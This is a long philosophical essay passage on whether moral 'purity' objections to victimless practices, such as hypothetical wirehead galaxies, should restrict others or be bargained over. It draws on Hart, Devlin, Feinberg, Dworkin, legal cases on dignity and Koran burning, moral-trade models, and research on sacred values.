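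Devlin did not think that a majority's dislike was enough to justify banning a practice. He said the lawmaker should ask what twelve randomly chosen jurors would agree on after discussion. Even then, he thought the law should allow as much freedom as society can safely bear, respect privacy where possible and be slow to act, because indignation may fade within a generation. He treated deep disgust as a sign that a practice was near the limits of toleration, but said it would be wrong to ban it on disgust alone, without a calm judgment that it injured society.

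Hart replied in *Law, Liberty, and Morality* (1963) that the rule about consent could instead be meant to protect people from their own choices. This is paternalism, which Mill rejected but Hart partly accepted. Devlin later answered that if the law may protect a man's body from his own choices, it may equally protect his morals.

Hart's main objection was that Devlin had no evidence. Societies have survived large changes in sexual morals, and Hart compared the claim that deviation destroys a society to the emperor Justinian's belief that homosexuality caused earthquakes. He suspected that Devlin had moved from the plausible claim that every society needs some shared morality to the much stranger claim that a society is identical to the morality it has at the moment, so that any change in that morality counts as the society's destruction.

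Parliament legalised sex in private between men over 21 in England and Wales in 1967, and society did not fall apart. A defender of Devlin can say that it became a different society, but if that is all "disintegration" means, not everyone has reason to fear it. Even so, scholarly opinion has moved towards Devlin. Lacey (2022), in *Patrick Devlin's The Enforcement of Morals revisited*, recalls that criminal law theorists in the mid-1960s generally thought Hart had won outright. In a journal issue marking the fiftieth anniversary of Hart's book, well over half the contributors thought Devlin had the better of the argument.

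Even if Devlin was right, his argument does little to support a purity objection. Hart distinguished a moderate thesis, that society may enforce morals because they hold it together, from an extreme one, that enforcing morals is worthwhile even if immorality harms nobody directly or indirectly. Devlin held the moderate thesis, which is about harm to a society's members. If the objectors live millions of light years from the wireheads and share no institutions with them, the two groups have no common bonds that wireheading could weaken.

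Hart also considered people who are distressed merely by the thought that others are misbehaving in private. He accepted that the distress was real, but argued that punishing people for causing it would amount to punishing them simply because others object, and would leave everyone free to do only what nobody seriously minded.

### Feinberg on offence and free-floating evils

Devlin also argued that liberals accept parts of the criminal law that seem to make sense only if the law enforces morality, and Joel Feinberg took this argument more seriously. Feinberg (1987), in *Unswept Debris from the Hart-Devlin Debate*, traced the subtlest example to James Fitzjames Stephen's 1873 attack on Mill. Judges give a heavier sentence to a servant who coldly robs a trusting employer than to one who yields to great temptation, though the loss may be the same. If the law is concerned only with harm, it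 is puzzling that wickedness affects the sentence. Hart had answered that whether to punish an act and how severely to punish it are separate questions, so wickedness can affect the second without settling the first.

In his four volumes on the limits of the criminal law (1984–88), Feinberg defined harm as a setback to someone's interests that also wrongs them. He thought harm to others was a good reason for a prohibition, and that serious offence could be one too. He illustrated the second claim by asking readers to imagine a bus ride on which the other passengers do a series of revolting things. Some eat vomit, and a group of mourners smashes a corpse's face with a hammer. You are not injured, but you can't get off the bus without missing your appointment.

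Feinberg weighed how intense this sort of offence is, how long it lasts and how easily people can avoid it against how much the conduct matters to those who engage in it and whether they could do it elsewhere. By this test, there is very little case for restricting a blissful galaxy, since nobody would need to visit it.

Many objectors would say the test misses their point, because they can be appalled by a thing without seeing it. Feinberg called their feeling "profound offence". The mutilation of a corpse upsets them because they think it wrong, not the other way round. A widow can complain on her own behalf about what someone does to her husband's body, but a stranger who reads about it has no such grievance. Feinberg therefore thought a ban for the stranger's sake would really be a ban on immorality as such.

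Feinberg called an evil "free-floating" if it gives nobody a grievance. He thought such evils carried a little weight against autonomy, but never enough to justify restraint. His examples included broken taboos, impure thoughts and the disappearance of a traditional way of life.

The writer Irving Kristol posed the hardest case for this position, in which well-paid gladiators freely agree to fight to the death before an adult audience. Almost nobody would allow it. Feinberg pointed to the danger from a public that had learned to enjoy killing, which is a reason about harm. If we stipulate that watching does not make the spectators any less gentle, part of the remaining objection is that the dead gladiator has lost a great deal, even if he agreed to the risk. Kristol's case is therefore a poor guide to wireheads, who lose nothing by their own standards.

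### Complaints that belong to somebody

Feinberg's distinction suggests a reason to treat harm and impurity differently even if both are bad. If I break your arm, you have a complaint against me. You can demand that I stop, accept an apology, take compensation or let the matter drop, and other people can judge how serious your complaint is by what happened to you. If I desecrate something in private and wrong nobody, I owe nobody an apology or compensation. An objector can still demand that I stop, but she cannot forgive me on the thing's behalf, and nothing that happened to her shows how much the violation should count.

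On this view, a wrong can matter even when nobody can collect damages. A murdered hermit with no relatives cannot be compensated, but he had a claim not to be killed. Others can press a claim for the sake of an animal, which cannot press one itself.

T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory on a similar idea in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). His test for whether an act wrongs people is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle that permitted it, and the objections must concern what the principle would mean for some individual. Scanlon agreed that we can have reasons to protect a canyon or a work of art for its own sake, but he thought these reasons fall outside what people owe to one another.

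If Temkin is right about the generation that wastes its resources, an outcome can be worse even though nobody has a complaint, so we can't infer from the absence of complaints that nothing bad has happened. The argument is stronger as a rule about coercion. When I stop you from doing something, I give you a complaint against me, and I owe you a justification that you could be expected to accept. That you were hurting someone is such a justification, but that you were defiling something is one only if you already share my view of what is sacred.

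Purity objectors can answer that they never agreed to a rule under which only harm or wrong to someone counts. Someone who believes that sacrilege is among the worst things will think the rule was written by people who give up nothing by accepting it.

### Leaving some preferences out of the count

So far the objectors have asked us to respect their condemnation as a moral judgment. They can also make the weaker request that we count their wishes alongside everyone else's. Two writers proposed excluding some wishes from that count.

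Ronald Dworkin, in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), distinguished personal preferences, about what one gets or does oneself, from external preferences, about what others get or do. He thought that counting external preferences would corrupt a utilitarian calculation by counting some people twice. His example was a choice between a swimming pool and a theatre, to which we can add numbers. In a town of eleven people, four want to swim and five want to act. The other two would use neither building, but they admire athletes and want the pool for the swimmers' sake. If only personal preferences count, the theatre wins by five votes to four. If the admirers' external preferences count too, the pool wins by six to five, because each swimmer's wish now counts for one and a half votes and each actor's for only one.

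External preferences can be hostile as well. Suppose that five people want the site for a wireheading clinic and four want it for a garden. The other two would use neither, but they think wireheading is degrading and vote for the garden to keep it out. The garden wins by six to five. The five lose the site because two neighbours who have no use for it despise the way they want to live. (Amartya Sen had proved in 1970 that meddling preferences of this kind can bring even a minimal personal liberty into conflict with what everyone unanimously prefers.)

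Hart replied to Dworkin in 1979 that nothing here is counted twice. The arithmetic is hard to dispute, since eleven people cast eleven votes. Striking out the admirers' votes would also leave two citizens with no say in what their town builds, which seems inconsistent with treating everyone as equals.

Dworkin then put the argument differently. In his new example, many people love a woman called Sarah and want her preferences to count double. A utilitarian who satisfies that wish will give Sarah more than anyone else, even though he adds up preferences because everybody counts the same. The same problem arises if Nazis want the preferences of Jews to count for less. This version works well against objectors who think that wireheads and their wishes deserve less consideration. It may not work as well against someone who gives wireheads' interests full weight but wants there to be no wireheading.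 Dworkin thought it did work there, because such a wish also treats one way of life as less worthy than another, and the calculation was supposed to be neutral between ways of life.

The economist John Harsanyi (1977) proposed a narrower exclusion, covering only antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that utilitarians help others out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige us to help him hurt another. In later work he favoured excluding external preferences in general.

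Harsanyi's first proposal would disqualify purity objections that come from ill will and admit others. It would exclude the objection of a man who wants low-caste families kept away from the village well because they disgust him, but admit that of a theologian who condemns surrogacy and wishes the surrogate mother well. Both might describe what they oppose as defilement, so anyone applying the rule has to judge their motives, and people are bad at judging motives, even their own.

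The wish that distant strangers not suffer is a problem for both proposals, because it too is an external preference. Suppose the owner of a remote planet enjoys hunting three captives, and ten people elsewhere, who will never meet any of them, want the hunt to stop. Under Dworkin's rule, the ten people's preferences don't count. He can say that this does no damage, because the captives' own wish not to be hunted is a personal preference and already counts. If we ignore how strong the preferences are, the three captives outvote the owner and the hunt ends.

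But if only people who own planets take part in the decision, the captives have no vote. Excluding external preferences then removes the votes of the ten sympathisers, the only people who could have voted on the captives' behalf, so the hunter wins by one vote to nil. Animals and people not yet born are in the same position whenever only living adults decide.

Harsanyi's first rule counts the ten sympathisers' wish because it is kind. But if the captives vote too, the sympathisers' votes are added to theirs, so three captives whom ten people pity have thirteen votes on their side, while three whom nobody has heard of have three. This is the unfairness Dworkin worried about, and in this case it disadvantages victims who have no sympathisers.

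One repair is to count an external preference only while it represents a being whose interests the procedure leaves out. The ten sympathisers' preferences would then count only while the interests of those they sympathise with were left out. The repaired rule would exclude a wish that there be no wireheads if the person holding it grants that the wireheads are flourishing and that nobody has violated their rights, because that wish represents no one. Believers may answer that they represent God. On this point, Mill quoted a Roman maxim that the gods can look after injuries to themselves.

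The repair shows that we can exclude purity preferences without also excluding compassion, but it gives no independent reason to exclude those preferences. Its appeal comes from the thought that the count is meant to represent beings with something at stake, which repeats the argument from complaints.

### What the legal moralists say now

Legal moralists deny that the criminal law should prohibit only acts that harm or wrong someone. Chomanski's *Should the State Prohibit the Production of Artificial Persons?* (2023) examines two recent versions of this view, by Antony Duff and Steven Wall, and argues that neither would justify a ban on building artificial persons to be willing servants.

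Duff holds that some acts deserve punishment for the wrong they involve, not for any harm that might follow. His examples are some racist insults and pornography that presents the torture or humiliation of one sex, or of some other group, as a source of sexual pleasure, even if a person watches it alone at home. Such acts violate the respect we owe one another because they imply that certain people do not fully count. Duff adds that conduct may seriously violate the dignity of those who take part in it "even if they freely consent".

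Wall argues that if the criminal law may properly promote the well-being of those who live under it, it may also promote their good character. On his account, well-being requires self-respect that one has earned. To earn it, a person must care about her character and pursue a sound idea of what is good rather than worthless or degrading activities.

Both arguments escape Mill's principle by widening the class of people with something at stake. Duff's wrongs have victims, the people whose standing the act denies. Wall's argument concerns the welfare of the person who engages in the degrading pursuit, and a hedonist could reject its second step. Neither argument relies on a free-floating evil. Together with Devlin's worry about society, they suggest that even moralists feel some pressure to say who is worse off or who has been wronged.

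The legal theorist Michael Moore comes closer to the extreme thesis that Hart described. He holds that wrongdoers deserve punishment, so the wrongness of an act is always some reason to punish it. But this supports a purity objection only if the act is wrong, and Moore doubts that much of the sexual conduct people have condemned is wrong.

Like most legal moralists, all three claim weight for these reasons and not a veto.

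### Dignity and public order in court

Courts have had to decide whether an activity can be banned when everyone taking part is willing. Manuel Wackenheim, a Frenchman with dwarfism, earned his living by letting nightclub customers throw him a short distance onto an air bed while he wore protective clothing. In 1991 the mayor of Morsang-sur-Orge, near Paris, banned a show. A court in Versailles overturned the ban, but in 1995 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, restored it. The judges held that respect for human dignity is part of public order, so the mayor could ban the show despite the safety measures and Wackenheim's consent, even if there was no local risk of disturbance.

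Wackenheim complained to the United Nations Human Rights Committee that the ban on dwarf tossing discriminated against him. He said that there was little work in France for people with dwarfism, and that dignity consisted in having a job. In *Wackenheim v. France* (2002) the committee found no discrimination. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public order, and that protecting public order involved considerations of human dignity.

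The French judges relied on dignity but classed it as public order. In French usage, public order ordinarily means safety, quiet and health, and nobody had established that the show threatened any of them. The judgment is less clear about whose dignity was at stake. If the show encouraged people to treat others with dwarfism as objects, those others had a complaint that Wackenheim could not waive for them. If only his own dignity was at stake, the court gave him a right that he could not give up and then enforced it against him. If it was the dignity of humanity in general, the ban rested on something close to a purity objection. The first reading offers the strongest defence of the ban, but it requires evidence about how other people with dwarfism fared, and the judges relied on none.

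In 1994 the city of Bonn banned the company Omega from running games in which players shot at one another with laser guns. The players wore jackets fitted with sensors, and nobody got hurt. The authorities called the games "playing at killing". Omega argued that the ban interfered with European trade, since its equipment came from a British firm that supplied such games lawfully in Britain. The German courts held that selling simulated killing as entertainment violated the human dignity that the constitution protects. The Federal Administrative Court added that the game could strengthen an attitude in players that denies other people's right to respect.

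In 2004 the EU's Court of Justice upheld Bonn's ban on games with human targets. Governments may restrict trade on grounds of public policy if there is a serious threat to a fundamental interest of society, and the court accepted that Germany could count dignity as such an interest even if other member states did not share its view of dignity. The court also noted that the ban covered only games with human targets.

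The ban rested mainly on dignity, which the courts considered as a matter of public policy. The worry about players' attitudes is a worry about harm, but the German courts did not require proof that anyone had become more violent. For people who disagree about what is degrading, the most useful feature of *Omega* is its territorial limit. The judgment allowed Germany to keep the game out of Bonn but gave it no power to close laser halls in Britain.

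Denmark repealed its blasphemy law in 2017. In 2023, after protesters had burned many copies of the Koran in public, its parliament voted by 94 to 77 to forbid the "inappropriate treatment" of texts important to recognised religions. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The government had first proposed to protect religious objects in general, but narrowed the bill after criticism. It defended the law mainly on security grounds, citing anger in Muslim countries and the risk of terrorism.

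The terms of the offence fit that defence. A person commits it only by acting in public or intending to spread the act more widely, so someone who burns a Koran alone at home and tells no one does not break the law. A legislature that thought the burning wrong in itself would have had no reason to exempt burnings in private. But the Danish parliament did not fully replace the purity objection with one about public safety, because what the law protects still depends on what believers hold sacred, and the law applies even to a burning that provokes no one.

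In one English case, prosecutors recast an objection to sacrilege as a charge about harm to people. On 13 February 2025 Hamit Coskun, an asylum seeker from Turkey, burned a Koran outside the Turkish consulate in London, shouting "Islam is the religion of terrorism" and cruder things. A man from a nearby building fetched a knife and slashed at him, and a passing delivery cyclist kicked him as he lay in the road. According to The Spectator Australia, prosecutors first accused Coskun of offending "the religious institution of Islam", then changed the charge after press attention. The new charge was religiously aggravated disorderly behaviour likely to cause people harassment, alarm or distress. A magistrates' court convicted him in June 2025 and, as the Law Gazette reports, fined him £240.

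Coskun appealed, and a judge and two magistrates reheard the case in October. Southwark Crown Court's judgment, *Rex v Hamit Coskun* (2025), begins by stating that England has no offence of blasphemy and that the criminal law "is not a mechanism that seeks to avoid people being upset". The court then looked for evidence of disorder and of likely distress. Coskun had been alone, in daylight, for two or three minutes, at a recognised place for political protest, and he had not aimed his words at anyone. Passers-by on the film did not hurry away or cross the road, and the court acquitted him.

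Prosecutors appealed to the High Court, arguing that burning a book on a London street was "an intrinsically disorderly act", and worse when the book was sacred. When pressed, they said they did not want every such burning to count as a crime. Warby and Obi (2026), in *DPP v Coskun*, dismissed the appeal on 27 February 2026, so the acquittal stands. They held only that the lower court could rationally conclude that Coskun had not been disorderly, and did not decide that question themselves. Someone who did the same outside a mosque, or to a particular worshipper's face, might well lose. Humanists UK, in *High Court upholds acquittal for Quran burning* (2026), welcomes the result but warns that public order law can still punish people for causing religious offence.

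The complaint in the English judgments was one of public order, so the prosecution had to point to people whom the burning was likely to distress. The sacredness of the book was not enough without such people, and dignity played no part in the judgments.

The prosecutors told the High Court that the knife attack was the best evidence of disorder. The Crown Court had disagreed. It said that anger is not the same as distress, and that judges should be wary of treating one person's conduct as criminal because of another person's crime. It quoted Lord Reid's 1972 warning that determined opponents may threaten a breach of the peace to silence a speaker they detest. The Danish government's choice is understandable, because it faced threats on a much larger scale and had citizens to protect. But if objectors can turn a purity objection into a question of public safety by using violence, the law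 gives the most protection to whatever the most violent objectors hold sacred.

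## The view that these objections count as preferences and can be traded

Some economists and philosophers would judge how much an objection should count by what the objector would give up to get her way, rather than by violence, which is a poor measure. They treat conduct that offends her sense of purity as a burden on her, like noise from a neighbour's workshop. She may offer money or part of her share of resources to the people who appal her if they will abstain, but she may not forbid the conduct.

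In Lorraine Hansberry's play *A Raisin in the Sun* (1959), a Black family in Chicago buys a house in a white district, and the family turns down the neighbours' offer to buy the house from them at a profit. *neighbourhood externalities* (2014), a blog post about the play, condemns the neighbours but calls the starting point liberal, because the family was free to buy the house and the neighbours had no power to keep it out, so they had to offer their own money. Having to pay restrains the neighbours, but it also means that their contempt counts as a preference on a par with the family's wish for a better home.

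### Moral distress as a cost

An externality is an effect on bystanders that the person causing it need not take into account, such as smoke from a factory. A moral externality is the effect of someone's conduct on people who think it is wrong. In *Economic accounts for repugnance*, Cserne describes how economists have modelled revulsion as a moral preference, as a moral externality, or through the idea of merit goods, which people should have more of than they would choose. Ng (2017), a welfare economist, argues that public policy analysts should consider repugnance and morality along with the usual goods and services.

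Rasmusen (1998), in *The Economics of Desecration*, compared desecration with pollution. A factory may poison a neighbor's trees, give off steam that is harmless but ugly, or burn a flag. Rasmusen asked what the difference was, since the steam and the burning flag both do their damage in the onlooker's mind. He also answered Mill's comparison between the bigot and the thief. He argued that a purse is useful to only one person at a time, whereas an opinion probably matters more to its holder than to any other single person, but a large crowd might together pay more to be rid of it than he would to keep it. Mill would have taken this as a reason not to settle such matters by payment.

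In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that governments should count these objections as costs. Before issuing a major regulation, American agencies generally have to list its costs and benefits, in money where they can. Suppose an agency is deciding how strictly to protect dolphins from tuna nets. Sam, a character in the paper, is unhappy when he hears that the nets have caught some. They argue that his unhappiness is a loss of welfare, so an agency that ignores it has miscounted, and that the best available measure of the loss is what Sam would pay to prevent it.

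Posner and Sunstein keep this loss separate from the wrong done to the dolphins. If everyone like Sam disappeared, there would be no such unhappiness to count, but killing dolphins needlessly would be just as wrong. Sam's willingness to pay measures only Sam's own loss from the nets. Similarly, if wireheading really is degrading, the number or wealth of the people who object does not make it more so.

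Agencies have already used the method. Regulators writing a rule against prison rape relied on a survey in which Americans outside prison valued preventing one case at over $300,000. Prison rape has a victim, so the objection to genetically modified food is closer to a purity objection. Some consumers consider such food "just wrong", apart from any effect on health or the environment. Posner and Sunstein's reasoning implies that an agency should count those consumers' distress too.

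If that distress counts, many other objections might count too. Posner and Sunstein mention people who would pay to ban same-sex marriage, contraceptives or Sunday trading, and they admit that their argument, taken to its limit, conflicts with the harm principle. They therefore let agencies ignore moral commitments that conflict with the constitution or with statutes, such as a belief in racial segregation. They add that a liberal could use their method only where there is also harm to others. They are doubtful about a bolder proposal by the judge Guido Calabresi, who would count the distress people feel when others trade in things like organs. Under that proposal, a bystander's disapproval could threaten many ordinary contracts.

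These limits come from law and liberal principles, not from the idea of counting welfare. A strict welfarist would count the segregationist's distress too. People dividing up the galaxies may have no constitution to appeal to, so they would first have to agree on whose distress to exclude, which would reopen the dispute between Mill and the moralists.

Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. An objector who owns a thousand galaxies can give up ten to be rid of something she finds mildly distasteful, while someone who is sickened by it but owns a single planet has almost nothing to offer.

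### The objector who never finds out

Parfit's example of the stranger on the train is a problem for anyone who counts purity objections as harms to the objector. Parfit wants the stranger to recover, but the recovery does nothing for Parfit because he never hears of it. If the stranger died instead and Parfit never heard, his wish would be frustrated, but his own life would seem no worse. Someone who objects to a wirehead galaxy but never learns of it is in the same position, and it is hard to say how the galaxy has harmed her.

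Parfit's restriction to desires about one's own life would exclude the objector's desire. Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, thinks this restriction excludes too much. Many fans want their team to win as strongly as they want anything for themselves, and supporting it is part of who they are, so a victory seems good for them even though the players win it. An objector might say the same about her desire that humanity should never debase itself. But fans normally learn the result. A fan who is shipwrecked before the final and never learns it is a much weaker counterexample, and the distant objector is more like this fan. Heathwood calls this the problem of remote desires and reports that philosophers have not agreed on a solution.

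Under Posner and Sunstein's rule, if someone would pay on principle to protect dolphins but would lose no welfare if they died, the amount she would pay does not count. Applied to wireheading, the rule excludes objections from people who condemn it without distress and from people who never learn it happened. An agency that followed the rule would count the distress that usually accompanies a purity objection, but not the objection itself.

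If these objections count as preferences, secrecy could be the easiest remedy. Rasmusen notes that under a Texas law against flag burning, which the US Supreme Court struck down in 1989, desecrating the flag was not a crime if nobody found out. This makes sense if the law protects onlookers' feelings, but anyone who thinks the flag is sacred will find it absurd.

### Trading over what each side thinks right

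An objector who bargains does not have to prove that she has lost anything. She only has to prefer the other party's abstention to what she gives in exchange. In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) uses this term for exchanges that are possible because the parties hold different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she cares about the suffering of animals, and Paul gives a tenth of his income to the global poor. They agree that she will donate 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty if he gives up meat. Both think the trade makes the world better, although neither has persuaded the other to change their moral views.

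People with opposite views can trade too. Rebecca is about to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity, and Christopher is about to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they both give the money to Oxfam instead. Victoria could also pay strangers to stop eating meat, which would be a moral gain for her and a financial gain for them. An objector who pays a hedonist not to make wireheads is making the same kind of trade.

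Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, applies the idea to the long-run future. Suppose most people want a future that is very good by common-sense standards, while a small group of utilitarians wants as much welfare as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take all the other galaxies within reach. Both would get nearly everything they want, because the majority has little use for more than one galaxy and the utilitarians do not mind which galaxies they get.

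Some groups could share galaxies instead of dividing them. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if the same resources can almost fully satisfy both. If one group values only bliss and another mainly wisdom, they might build a single society of blissful and wise beings. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about views on which each extra galaxy is worth as much as the last, since the ideal use of a galaxy on one such view may be nearly worthless on another. Two people who prize worship but pray to different gods may have less to offer each other than either could offer an environmentalist, even though their values are more alike.

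Purity objections disrupt the Milky Way bargain, in which the majority keeps our galaxy and the utilitarians get the others. If the majority thinks wireheads are an abomination wherever they are, it will not be content to let the utilitarians fill every other galaxy with them. It will also have to offer the utilitarians something in return for not creating wireheads.

In an example of such a purchase, objectors and hedonists own 100 galaxies each. The hedonists score a galaxy of wireheads at 1. They score a galaxy at 0.8 if its minds get their pleasure from friendship and work, because those minds need more resources for the same pleasure. They score the objectors' galaxies at 0. The objectors score each of their own galaxies at 1, each wirehead galaxy at −0.5, and each hedonist galaxy without wireheads at 0.

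Without a deal, the hedonists make wireheads everywhere and score 100, while the objectors score 100 − 50 = 50. Suppose the objectors offer *k* of their galaxies if the hedonists make no wireheads. The hedonists would then score 0.8 × (100 + *k*), which is better than 100 if *k* is more than 25. The objectors would score 100 − *k*, which is better than 50 if *k* is less than 50. If the objectors give up 40 galaxies, the hedonists score 112 and the objectors 60, so both are better off by their own standards.

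If the objectors minded less and scored each wirehead galaxy at −0.2, they would start from 80 and give up at most 20 galaxies. The hedonists want at least 25, so there would be no deal and the wireheads would stay. At the other extreme, an objector who would give up all she owns to prevent wireheading may lose nearly all of it, because a shrewd hedonist would ask for 99 galaxies. Objecting more strongly increases what others can demand from her but doesn't give her a veto.

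This assumes that the hedonists may do as they like until somebody compensates them for stopping. Suppose instead that they need the objectors' permission, and that a wirehead galaxy again scores −0.5 for the objectors. Without permission the hedonists score 80, so they would give up at most 20 galaxies to get it. The objectors would want more than 33, so there is no deal. Again there are no wireheads, as we would expect from the economist Ronald Coase's theorem about bargaining without obstacles, but the objectors now score 100 instead of 60. Whoever decides the starting point decides who must compensate whom, and the idea of trade gives no basis for choosing it.

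The majority bans that Moorhouse and MacAskill warn about are possible because a vote doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Suppose a hundred people own one galaxy each, and ten of them want wireheads. Each of the ten would abstain in return for a quarter of a galaxy, or 2.5 galaxies in all. The other ninety slightly dislike the idea, and each would give up a fiftieth of a galaxy to prevent it, or 1.8 in all. The ten would therefore go ahead if the others had to compensate them for abstaining, but would lose a vote by ninety to ten.

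### Bluffs, exaggeration and threats

Rasmusen doubted that real bargains over sacred things would succeed. In his example, Smith's followers revere a flag. If Jones burned a copy, they would suffer $3,000 worth of pain and he would get $500 worth of pleasure. If they could bargain freely, the flag would survive whether or not Jones had a right to burn it. But neither side can see what the other feels, so both will bluff. The followers may find haggling over the flag so offensive that a deal is not worth having. Each follower also hopes that the others will pay.

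Hold-outs make such a trade harder. Suppose ten people would each get $200 worth of pleasure from burning the flag, and the followers suffer the full $3,000 loss if even one person burns it. Buying out all ten for $200 each would cost $2,000 and leave the followers better off. But each of the ten wants to sell last, because once nine have sold for a total of $1,800, the tenth can demand almost $3,000. The followers can foresee paying nearly $4,800 in total, so they may never start buying.

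Rasmusen concluded that the state should regulate desecration as it regulates pollution, if the venerators lose more than the desecrators gain. This goes beyond letting objectors trade, since a ban replaces the trade and officials have to estimate what the objectors would have given up. People who have to give up their own galaxies have a reason to understate how much they mind, in the hope that others will contribute instead. If an official asks them and somebody else bears the loss, they have a reason to overstate it. In the example above, objectors who would give up only 20 galaxies can get the official to stop the wireheads by saying they would give up 50.

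Even honest answers about willingness to pay may be too high. Posner and Sunstein imagine a survey in which the average American would pay $5 a year to protect fish in the Atlantic, which comes to more than $1 billion nationally. There could easily be a thousand such causes, which at $5 each would cost every respondent $5,000 a year. The median household then earned about $56,000. People seem to answer each question as if it were the only one. Charitable donations are better evidence because they involve real money, but people might give more if they knew that everyone else was giving too.

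Payment can also change what people object to. Rasmusen thought the law should protect symbols partly for the reason it protects inventions. Making a piece of cloth sacred takes effort, and people will make less effort if anyone may burn it. But if a group could charge others for offending it, it would also have a reason to hold more things sacred and to teach its children to take more offense.

Threats are more dangerous than exaggeration. Suppose the hundred galaxies next to the objectors belong to people who have no interest in wireheads and mean to plant gardens. The objectors score 100 if the gardeners keep quiet, but expect to score only 50 if the gardeners announce a wirehead programme and they believe it. Handing over 30 galaxies to stop the programme would leave the objectors with 70, so they agree, and the gardeners gain 30 galaxies by giving up something they never wanted to do.

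Ord recognises the danger that a man who gives animals no moral weight might take up meat just so that vegetarians would pay him to give it up. The buyer needs what Ord calls counterfactual trust, the assurance that the seller would not have abstained anyway. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts unbreakable, but a contract cannot show what the seller would have done without it. Friends may know each other well enough to judge that.

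Ord is confident that such incentives would not make moral trade worse than no trade, because people would stop making offers if they believed that the offers did more harm than good. This may be too optimistic, because an objector who makes an offer gets the abstention she paid for, while the threats it encourages may target other objectors. She may therefore have good reason to keep paying even when objectors as a whole would do better if nobody paid. Objectors could agree to pay only people who made wireheads before the first offer. But this would give nothing to people who sincerely came to want wireheads later, and during a first division of the galaxies nobody would have a record of making them.

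*Convergence and Compromise* treats threats as a serious danger to the value of the future. In its example, Alice threatens to mistreat animals unless Bob, who cares about them, gives her resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world would have been better without Alice. If bad things weigh more heavily than good ones, threats that people carry out could destroy most of the future's value while using only a small part of its resources. People with better moral views may also be less willing to make threats, and could lose most of what they have to those who do. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everybody would accept a legal system that reliably prevented threats.

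### Values that resist a price

The objectors discussed so far would drop their objections for some amount of money. Psychologists call a value "sacred" if its holder refuses to trade it for money or other ordinary goods. If purity objections usually express sacred values, it may be impossible to settle them by payment.

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Philip Tetlock and colleagues studied how people react when others consider such trades. American students read about a hospital administrator who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant to save a boy called Johnny or on the hospital's other needs. They condemned the administrator if he chose the other needs. If he chose Johnny, they thought less of him when he had deliberated for a long time than when he had decided at once. But when the choice was between Johnny and another dying boy, they respected him more for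 thinking it over. People seem to find it shameful even to consider trading a life for money, whereas they see a choice between two lives as tragic but not shameful.

In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Jonathan Baron and Sarah Leshner asked whether people mean it when they say that no benefit could justify some act. Many participants gave up their absolute claims after being asked to look for counterexamples. Participants also accepted trade-offs when the harm was small or unlikely enough and the benefit was large. Findings like these led some researchers to call such values "pseudosacred". But it is easy to abandon a principle in a questionnaire, especially if you had not thought much about it before.

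Kidney sales are a better test, because thousands of people die waiting for a transplant. The economists Julio Elías, Nicola Lacetera and Mario Macis ran two experiments on Americans' attitudes to paying donors. The first, published in 2015, had 3,417 participants. Support for organ payments was 52 per cent among those who received no special information and 71 per cent among those who read about how payments could relieve the shortage.

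In *Paying for Kidneys?* (2019), the same economists asked 2,666 Americans to judge kidney donation systems that differed in how much the donor received, in what form and from whom, and in how many more transplants would result. Many participants supported or opposed payment however many transplants it produced, but about 20 per cent switched to supporting it once the gain was large enough. Participants particularly disliked systems in which the patient paid the donor directly, because they thought this unfair.

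When people in a single population answer the same question, some can raise objections that large enough benefits would outweigh, while others object whatever the benefits. The dislike of direct payment by patients also suggests that much of the opposition is about justice between rich and poor patients, since someone who thought that any payment defiled the body would have no reason to care who paid. The End Kidney Deaths Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2024, would avoid this unfairness by giving people who donate a kidney to a stranger a tax credit of $10,000 a year for five years.

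Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, tested people with much more at stake, surveying 601 Jewish settlers in the West Bank and Gaza, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students, half of whom identified with Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. *Reframing Sacred Values* contrasts random samples from the same conflict with the self-recruited American students in much of the earlier research. Ginges and colleagues called participants moral absolutists if they said that their people should never compromise on the issue, however great the benefit. Among the settlers, 46 per cent said this about giving up land.

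Each participant read one of three randomly assigned versions of a hypothetical peace deal. In one experiment with settlers, the basic version was that Israel would give up 99 per cent of the West Bank and take in no Palestinian refugees. The second version added a billion dollars a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Since Israel would take in no refugees under any version, this concession was meant to add nothing material to the deal.

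Offers of money made settlers and students who were not absolutists less opposed to the deal, as an economist would expect, but made absolutists angrier and more supportive of violence against it. A symbolic concession from the other side had the opposite effect on absolutists. It roughly halved the odds of intense anger and disgust among absolutist students, and the odds that absolutist refugees would say they would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Participants did not think the symbolic deals were more likely to bring peace, so the concession itself seems to have mattered to them.

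The deals were hypothetical, and anger at an offer in a survey does not prove that someone would refuse a real one. But Ginges and colleagues also quote political figures who spoke similarly. Ghazi Hamad, a Hamas spokesman, said in 2006 "let Israel apologize for our tragedy in 1948", and added that the two sides could then talk about negotiating the right of return.

For the galaxies, this suggests that exchanging sacred things may work where money fails. The hedonists might promise never to turn human beings into wireheads, and the objectors might give up a ban that they regard as a duty. Ord suggests something close to this, a special currency that people could exchange only for moral services, partly to avoid unease about mixing sacred and ordinary values. In the American elections of 2000 and 2004, voters in different states used websites to swap votes, and a federal appeals court later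 drew a similar line, defending the practice so long as it took place "honestly and without money changing hands".

The absolutists in these experiments also heard what they would get for giving up something sacred, whereas the objectors in the trade with the hedonists spend ordinary resources to protect it. Believers have often done this with a clear conscience. Medieval religious orders, for instance, raised money to ransom Christian captives. The results therefore count most heavily against a rule under which hedonists pay objectors for permission. Under that rule an absolutist may refuse any sum, but if she has to pay, she can offer no more than she owns. Coase's prediction then fails, and whether there are any wireheads at all may depend on which side has to pay.

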